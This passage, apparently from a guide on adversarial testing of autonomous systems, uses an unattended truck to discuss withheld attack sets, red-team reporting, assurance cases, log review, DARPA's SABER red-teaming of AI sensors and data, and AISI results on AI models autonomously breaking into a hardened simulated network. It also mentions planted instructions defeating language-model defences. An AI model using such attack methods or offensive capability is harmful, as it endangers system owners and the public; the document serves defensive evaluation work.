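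After a search finds failures, testers can estimate the failure rate by sampling new runs at random. Suppose the search shows that failures are concentrated on steep bends in fog, which make up 1% of normal driving. Testers draw new runs at random from that 1%, and 30% of them fail. Steep bends in fog therefore add 0.3 percentage points to the truck's overall failure rate. That figure is useful for ordinary accidents, but 30% may be closer to the failure rate under attack, because a thief who knows about the weakness will wait for fog.

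A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. The Department of Defense points out that the method needs sufficiently representative models, and a search can't find a failure that the simulation can't produce. Testers can check the search by adding a known fault to the simulated truck and counting how many runs the search needs to find it.

### Attacks the developers have not seen

Developers who know the test can tune the truck to pass it. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) suggests that testers may have to assume this, in which case they can't treat a result with no failures as if it came from a random sample.

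The US military addresses this by keeping some of the data secret from developers. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) distinguishes four sets of data for systems that use machine learning. Developers train the model on the first set and tune it on the second. They share the third with the testers, so that both sides measure the trained model in the same way. The fourth, the independent test set, must not contain any examples from the other three, and testers may not share it with the developers. It must represent real operations, allow for erroneous inputs and include examples unlike those in training. Under the manual, this set should also grow over time.

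For the truck, the independent set would contain attacks as well as ordinary scenes. If the truck fails against 1% of the shared attacks and 12% of the withheld ones, the developers have probably fitted their defences to the attacks they knew about. They might have done so without intending to cheat, by fixing whatever failed.

Requiring only that the shared and withheld sets have no attack example in common is a weak requirement, because two recordings of the same spoofed drive, made one second apart, are different examples but almost the same test. Withholding whole categories is safer, such as every attack by one red team or every attack on one stretch of road. Once the developers have seen a failure in enough detail to repair it, that attack belongs in the shared set, and the testers need a new one.

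The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. It would therefore cover the truck's obstacle detector but not a language model that reads detour signs. Withholding attacks makes just as much sense when testing the language model, since many defences against planted instructions failed when the attacks changed.

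### Reporting a red-team result

A red team that fails to break into a truck can report only that it did not succeed with the access, knowledge and time it had. Calling the truck secure would be a claim about every possible attacker. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* sets a similar standard for software, requiring a claim of security against limited attackers to state their budget, their access and what counts as a success.

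An invented report on the truck might contain the following:

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| What counted as a success | Truck leaves its lane or route, or stops for more than five minutes outside a lay-by |
| Access | Roadside and radio range; no logins and no time alone with the truck |
| Knowledge | Design documents, including the detector's limits; no source code |
| Effort | Four testers for ten days, 320 hours in total, with $40,000 of equipment |
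| Attempts | 212 attempts in one campaign |
| Software version | 4.2, unchanged throughout |
| Conditions | Dry, in daylight, with a full load and no radio contact from kilometre 22.5 to 67.5 |
| Interventions | No takeovers; two runs void and repeated after a stop to protect an aircraft |
| Check on the team | Same equipment diverted an unprotected truck at the second attempt |
| Result | No successes; truck came within 10 cm of leaving its lane |

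The team had no logins, so the result has little bearing on a thief who buys one. It also tested only in dry weather, when lidar matching works best, so the result may not hold in wet weather. The 10 cm figure suggests that a slightly better attack might have succeeded, which readers would not have known if the report had said only "secure". The version number matters because an update may invalidate the result.

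The number of attempts needs particular care. Dividing 3 by the 212 attempts gives a bound of 1.4%, but those attempts all belonged to one campaign. Kaur gives an example of confusion over units from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an early language model. Anthropic reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts, but it had sampled five responses to each prompt. Readers can't work out what share of the 1,640 responses was harmful, which is the more relevant figure because users receive individual responses.

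Most developers publish even less. In a preliminary review of nine public documents on leading AI models, Kaur found only one result reported with exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. Kaur works for a company laboratory and has not yet published the full review, but anyone can check this finding against the documents.

Testers should report a successful attack in the same detail. If the team gets in after 290 hours of work with access to the design documents, the owner knows roughly what the attack requires and can judge whether a thief would go to that much effort for one load.

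### An assurance case for the truck

The owner now has simulated runs, live runs, a proof and a red-team report, none of which alone justifies releasing the truck. An assurance case connects them by stating a top claim, dividing it into supporting claims, and giving the evidence and assumptions each one depends on.

The truck's top claim could be: "With software version 4.2, a thief who has no login, no inside help and at most ten days to prepare is unlikely to injure anyone or steal the load while the truck is out of contact." The claim is long because it includes the limits from the red-team report. The evidence below is invented.

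| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| False sensor signals do not take the truck out of its lane | 1,620 simulated attacks, 60 live runs and the red team's campaign | The thief cannot weaken the lidar match while she spoofs the satellite signal |
| An intruder in the radio or camera software cannot control the brakes or steering | Formal proof that the programs are separate, and a red team that started inside the camera software and got no further | Workers wired the finished truck as the design shows |
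| After detecting an attack, the truck reaches a safe place to stop | Testers triggered the fallback at 200 points on the route, and the truck reached a lay-by each time | Nobody is waiting at the lay-by |

The owner can use a list of the assumptions to decide where to spend the next part of the budget. An inspector can check the wiring in a day, but combined attacks on lidar and satellite navigation need a new series of tests.

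It is hard to give the whole case a reliable probability. If each of the three supporting claims is 95% likely to be true and they are independent, there is an 86% chance that all of them are true. But the 95% would be a guess, and the claims may not be independent, because one skilled intruder could make two of them fail together. The Department of Defense recommends assurance cases but acknowledges that overall confidence in one is difficult to assess. Assurance cases also take a lot of time to write and maintain.

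A more basic objection is that assurance cases invite confirmation bias. The people who write them usually work for the company that wants to release the truck. They start with the conclusion and look for evidence to support it, so they may leave out an unfavorable test or call it unrepresentative. A neat diagram can make the resulting argument look rigorous even if it is weak.

The department partly addresses this by having authors record and respond to possible "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be false. But authors will tend to choose defeaters they can answer, so it is better to assign separate reviewers to defeat the case. These reviewers need access to every test, including void runs and abandoned series, and the authority to stop the release.

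Such a reviewer might start with the owner's rule on stops, which sets a five-minute limit outside lay-bys but no limit inside them. A thief could set off the alarm, as described earlier, and have an accomplice waiting with a van at the nearest lay-by. The load would then be stolen even though all three supporting claims were true. The owner could fit stronger locks and time how long a team with power tools takes to open them. Otherwise, the top claim has to be limited to injuries.

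Reviewers can share the authors' blind spots, especially if they come from the same industry. The owner can roughly estimate how much they miss by planting errors in the case, such as a test report for the wrong software version. If the reviewers find six of ten planted errors and 12 genuine ones, and they detect both kinds at the same rate, there are about 20 genuine errors, eight of them undiscovered. The real number is probably higher, because planted errors are usually easier to spot than ones nobody has thought of.

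## Keeping the evidence valid after release

Suppose the reviewers accept the assurance case, and the truck goes into service with software version 4.2. A month later the developers release version 4.3, and nobody knows how much of the evidence still applies.

Most updates will do no harm, but the risk adds up. If each monthly update has a 3% chance of introducing a weakness that the original tests would have caught, the chance of at least one such weakness after a year is 1 − 0.97^12, or 31%.

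Evidence can also stop being valid when the truck hasn't changed. On a new route, the lidar may match the map less well, or the stretch without radio contact may be longer. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper on military software, argues that validation under normal conditions provides no evidence of how a model behaves once an adversary is present. It recommends continuous testing instead of a single test before approval. Tests against last year's attackers are more useful than tests with no attacker, but they become less useful as attackers improve.

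### How quickly attacks may get cheaper

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well AI models can attack computer systems without human help. One measure is how long a task, in hours of a human expert's time, the best models can complete 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was every 4.7 months. The first rate multiplies the length by 2.8 in a year, and the second by 5.9.

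Two later models exceeded both trends, but AISI doesn't know whether this is the start of a faster trend. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, so the estimates for long tasks are rough. AISI also limits how much computing each model can use per task, so its results understate what the models can do.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder test, set in a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The models had to gain control of the Windows computers in the company's research department. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12.

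Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of $429 and 42.6 hours per success for GPT-6 Astra, and $168 and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra. The cost fell by 61% between the two models. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

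A similar fall in cost could make some attacks on the truck profitable. Suppose an attack costs $40,000 and the stolen load would sell for $10,000. One fall of 61% would cut the cost to about $15,700, and a second would cut it to about $6,100, which is less than the thief would get for the load.

AISI's results don't show that attacks on trucks are getting cheaper at this rate. The simulated network had no sensors, motors or vehicle radio links, and a model can't physically place a spoofer by the road. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, and a configuration mistake let the models start further inside the network than intended. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade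 a capable security team.

The test had no security team, which makes it less realistic for a large company but more realistic for an unattended machine. Time is a bigger obstacle, because even the fastest run took more than five hours and the truck is out of contact for only 45 minutes. An intruder would do better to attack the control room's logins or the update server, which are online all day and may run on a network like the simulated one.

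The truck's assurance case assumes that the thief has no login, so the owner should recheck that assumption first. If AI makes it much easier to break into the update server, the altered update's score for attacker cost might rise from 2 to 4. Its total would then be 40, tied with the false obstacle at the top of the ranking.

Safeguards on commercial models give the owner some time. AISI found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

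### Which changes trigger which tests

Repeating every test after every update would take too long. The 1,620 simulated satellite attacks need about five days on one computer, and 60 live runs need another four days of continuous driving. The owner can instead decide in advance which tests each kind of change requires:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Position filter, sensor or camera software | False signals in simulation, then live runs near the point of failure; false alarms on recorded trips |
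| Language model or its instructions | Planted signs and emails with new adaptive attacks; ordinary tasks |
| Operating system, radio software or a supplier's component | Cooperative search for weaknesses; attempts to get from that component to the brakes |
| New route or longer gap in contact | Attack ranking; fallback at many points on the route; a full-length run |
| Worn tyres, a new season or different loads | False alarms on recorded trips; braking distance |
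| Newly published attack, or a large fall in an attack's cost | Attack ranking; the new attack and variations of it |

Every update should also be tested against a short set of old attacks. Some test results should have an expiry date even if nothing seems to have changed, because a supplier may alter a component without telling the owner. Engadget reports that the NCSC now considers any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier outdated.

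Urgent security fixes leave little time for testing. The NCSC advises organisations to deal with weaknesses within hours rather than days, but a fix for the radio software could break the sensor comparison. Ten computers can simulate about 530 trips in four hours, enough for a quick check. The owner could then install the fix on a few trucks that stay in radio contact, and stop the others from driving unattended until the remaining tests are complete. Sending the others out sooner would be risky, because they would have either a known weakness or a fix that was not fully tested.

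### Reading the logs after each trip

The separate recorder that testers use during trials is also useful in service. It can add a hash of the previous entry to each log entry and sign the entry with a key that the main computer can't read. If an intruder later changes an entry, the hashes no longer match.

When the truck returns, staff should copy the log before anyone restarts or updates the truck, since either could erase traces of an intrusion. They can then examine it in four steps:

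1. Check the signatures and hashes, to find out whether anyone altered the log after the recorder wrote it.
2. Count the entries. At one per second, 45 minutes should produce 2,700, so a log with 2,640 is missing a minute.
3. Compare the log with records from outside the truck, such as delivery times, roadside cameras and the energy it took to recharge.
4. Compare the installed software with the approved copy.

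The third step is necessary because the recorder will also sign a false position that the truck has accepted.

Reviewers often won't be able to tell an attack from an ordinary fault. RAND's *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems* warns that this ambiguity can lead governments to misjudge an incident, and recommends reviews after significant attacks. For a truck fleet, reviewers can keep a list of unexplained events and look for patterns. Suppose trucks make ten unexplained stops in a month on the 45 km without contact. If the stops happened at random places, the chance of three or more in the same kilometre would be about 5%. A cluster like that would therefore justify a site visit, although the cause may be a badly placed road sign.

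An attack that sets off no alarm goes unnoticed until someone reads the log. If it begins 30 minutes into a 90-minute trip, staff can discover it at the earliest when the trip ends, 60 minutes later. If they read logs once a week, it can take seven days. In a fleet of 40 trucks that each make one trip a day, the attacker could repeat the attack on up to 280 trips in that time.

Delays are much longer at sea. Suppose an unattended ship returns every 60 days, staff take three days to read its log, and each reading has a 50% chance of revealing an attack. An attack that starts at a random moment continues for an average of 30 days before the ship returns and three more while staff read the log. Each failed reading adds 60 days, and on average one reading fails before the attack is found. The average time to discovery is therefore 93 days.

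A short daily satellite message could reduce this, even if it contained only the latest hash, the ship's position and the number of alarms. An intruder might falsify the position or block the message, but she could not later rewrite the log without creating a mismatch with the hashes already ashore. A missing message would also be a reason to investigate.

### Red teams on trucks in service

Before release, a red team usually attacks a clean, fully updated truck. Trucks in service miss updates, and technicians leave maintenance ports open. If four of 40 trucks have missed an update, a red team that picks five at random has only a 43% chance of including at least one of them. It is better to check the software version on every truck automatically, then let the team choose the trucks that look weakest.

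The team can take a truck from the fleet without warning and test it with false signals on a closed track. The team should do nothing that could affect the driving of a truck working on public roads. It could, for example, break in at the depot and leave a harmless file. Only the team, a safety officer and one senior manager should know beforehand.

The harmless file also tests the people who read the logs. If they find six of ten such files, the owner can estimate that one reading has roughly a 60% chance of revealing an intrusion. In the ship example, a 60% chance instead of 50% reduces the average time to discovery from 93 days to 73.

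### DARPA's SABER programme

Military red teams have little experience of this work. DARPA's *SABER* (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) states that researchers have not demonstrated attacks on AI in operational settings, so the security risks of battlefield systems that use AI "remain largely unknown". The agency set up the SABER program to build a red team that can assess such systems with physical, cyber and electronic attacks.

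DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) describes two nine-month exercises within a 24-month programme. In the first, the red team tries to slow an autonomous ground vehicle on its way to a destination. In the second, it tries to make drones fail missions such as reconnaissance. Each exercise has four experiments, each lasting a week. The team uses only existing tools in the first experiment, to provide a baseline.

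The team may print a pattern that confuses a camera, interfere with a sensor's signals or break into the database that supplies training images. It is not allowed to take over the steering directly, because the programme covers only attacks on the AI components and the data they use. Nathaniel Bastian, who runs SABER, told SIGNAL Media in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had focused too much on the model and neglected the sensors, data links and software around it.

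DARPA scores the red team with the formula

*ARTE* = 1 / (*w*₁*P* + *w*₂*T* + *w*₃*C*).

*P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one, much like the resilience score *R*. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of the attack, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the weights *w* depend on the exercise. DARPA wants the score to rise 40% above the baseline by the end of each exercise.

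A higher score doesn't always mean that the attack did more damage. Suppose all three weights are one third, *P* is 0.8, and *T* and *C* are both 0.5. The score is 1.67, so the target is 2.33. The team could reach it by cutting the vehicle's performance, *P*, to 0.29, or by leaving *P* at 0.8 and making the attack about twice as quick and cheap. Both results are useful, but an owner needs to see *P*, *T* and *C* separately to tell them apart.

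DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the experiments will vary how much the team knows about the target and how stealthy its attacks are. The team also has to deal with several sensors at once, which isn't the case in many academic attacks. The exercises exclude generative AI. DARPA will also judge the attacks partly by their effect on the decisions of a human on the loop, so the results may not show how an unattended vehicle copes.

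DARPA doesn't appear to have published any results as of December 2026. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract in February, and Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May. If the 24 months began in February 2026, the ground exercise would run until February 2027 and the drone exercise until November 2027. Participants need DARPA's approval to publish, and much of the work is secret, so outsiders may never see detailed results.

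### When to withdraw a system

The owner should decide before release what would end unattended operation, because it is harder to be strict once customers depend on the trucks. Reasons might include:

- A red team or a real attacker takes a truck off its route while working within the limits in the assurance case.
- Log entries are missing or altered, and staff can't explain why within a day.
- Someone extracts a key from one truck that works on others.
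- A retest is overdue, or a supplier stops fixing weaknesses in its component.

A damaged log may affect only one truck, but a shared key affects the whole fleet. After a withdrawal, the trucks could keep working with a safety driver or on routes with continuous radio contact.

Another option is to return to earlier software. In Manual 5000.101, the Department of Defense tells its test organisations to support automatic alerts on systems in service and the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. But the earlier version may contain a weakness that the newer one fixed. A truck that correctly rejects old updates will also reject the earlier version unless the developers sign it again as a new release.

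A withdrawal order can't reach a truck that is out of contact, so the truck could be required to get a signed permit, valid for 24 hours, before it enters the unattended stretch. A ship on a 60-day voyage would need a permit that lasted until the ship returned or could receive another by satellite. If the ship stopped whenever a permit expired, an attacker could stop it by blocking the renewal.

### Process or performance

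The main rules differ in whether they require evidence that a system withstands attack or only a documented process for managing the risk.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Department Manual 5000.101 | In effect since 9 December 2024 | Tests that include attacks on the AI model and its data |
| UN Regulation 155, on vehicle cybersecurity | In force since 2021; mandatory for all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024 | An audited process, plus tests of the protections |
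| ISO/SAE 21434, the car industry's standard | Published in 2021; voluntary | Mainly a documented process |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law in force; duties for high-risk systems begin in December 2027 or August 2028 | Resilience to attack, with no prescribed attack test |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Control systems that withstand foreseeable malicious attempts, with no prescribed attack test |
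| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026; most others from 11 December 2027 | Secure design and regular security tests, with no common pass mark |

The US manual comes closest to requiring performance under attack. It also requires programme managers to define what will trigger new tests after a system enters service, and requires test plans to allow for new sensors, new data and changing threats. But it lets testers define what counts as an adequate test. It also excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI, so it does not cover the neural networks that flew the XQ-58A.

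Regulation 155 requires the manufacturer to test its protections and the approval authority to check a sample of them on a real vehicle. The authority concentrates on the risks that the manufacturer rated as high, so threats that the manufacturer underestimated may not be independently tested. ISO/SAE 21434 helps manufacturers organise this work, but a company can follow it without showing how often attacks on the finished vehicle succeed.

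The EU's other laws mostly don't apply to the truck. The Cyber Resilience Act and the Machinery Regulation exclude most type-approved road vehicles, and Article 15 of the AI Act doesn't apply to them directly. These laws matter more for warehouse robots and other machines that stay off public roads. The EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties in 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. AI built into regulated products has a later deadline than other high-risk AI.

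International rules for automated driving rely on the same process. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping with a driver ready to take over, and accepts compliance with Regulation 155 as evidence of protection against cyberattacks. In January 2026, a UN working party finished drafting a broader regulation for automated driving, with a vote scheduled for June. The draft combines an audit of the manufacturer's safety management with a safety case, driving tests and monitoring in service.

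The International Maritime Organization planned a voluntary code for autonomous ships in May 2026 and a mandatory one in force from 2032. The code sets goals instead of prescribing test attacks. Owners should check the final text and legal status of the driving regulation and the ship code before relying on them.

### Whether the law should prescribe attacks

None of these rules gives buyers a common score. If regulators required every truck to be tested against the same 100 attacks, buyers could compare trucks, and a small manufacturer would know what it had to achieve. A common test would also expose companies whose protection is weak despite excellent paperwork.

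The objection is that developers would build their trucks to withstand those 100 attacks. Volkswagen similarly programmed its diesel cars to recognise laboratory emissions tests and reduce pollution only during them. Developers can get a similar result without cheating if they fix only what fails the official test. Official tests also become outdated quickly. AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy network and expected it to outlast 2026, and amending a regulation can take years.

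Regulators could combine a public test with attacks that developers haven't seen. Suppose truck A stops 98 of 100 public attacks and 60 of 100 withheld ones, while truck B stops 90 and 85. A does better on the public test, but B is probably safer against a new attacker. The scores on withheld attacks are still comparable if both trucks face the same attacks in the same year.

Testing with a secret, regularly updated set of attacks seems better than either a fixed list or a purely documented process, but it is more expensive. An independent body would have to develop new attacks each year, keep them secret and publish them once they were out of date. It would also need to let a red team choose some attacks for each truck, because even a secret list can miss a weakness that only one model has.
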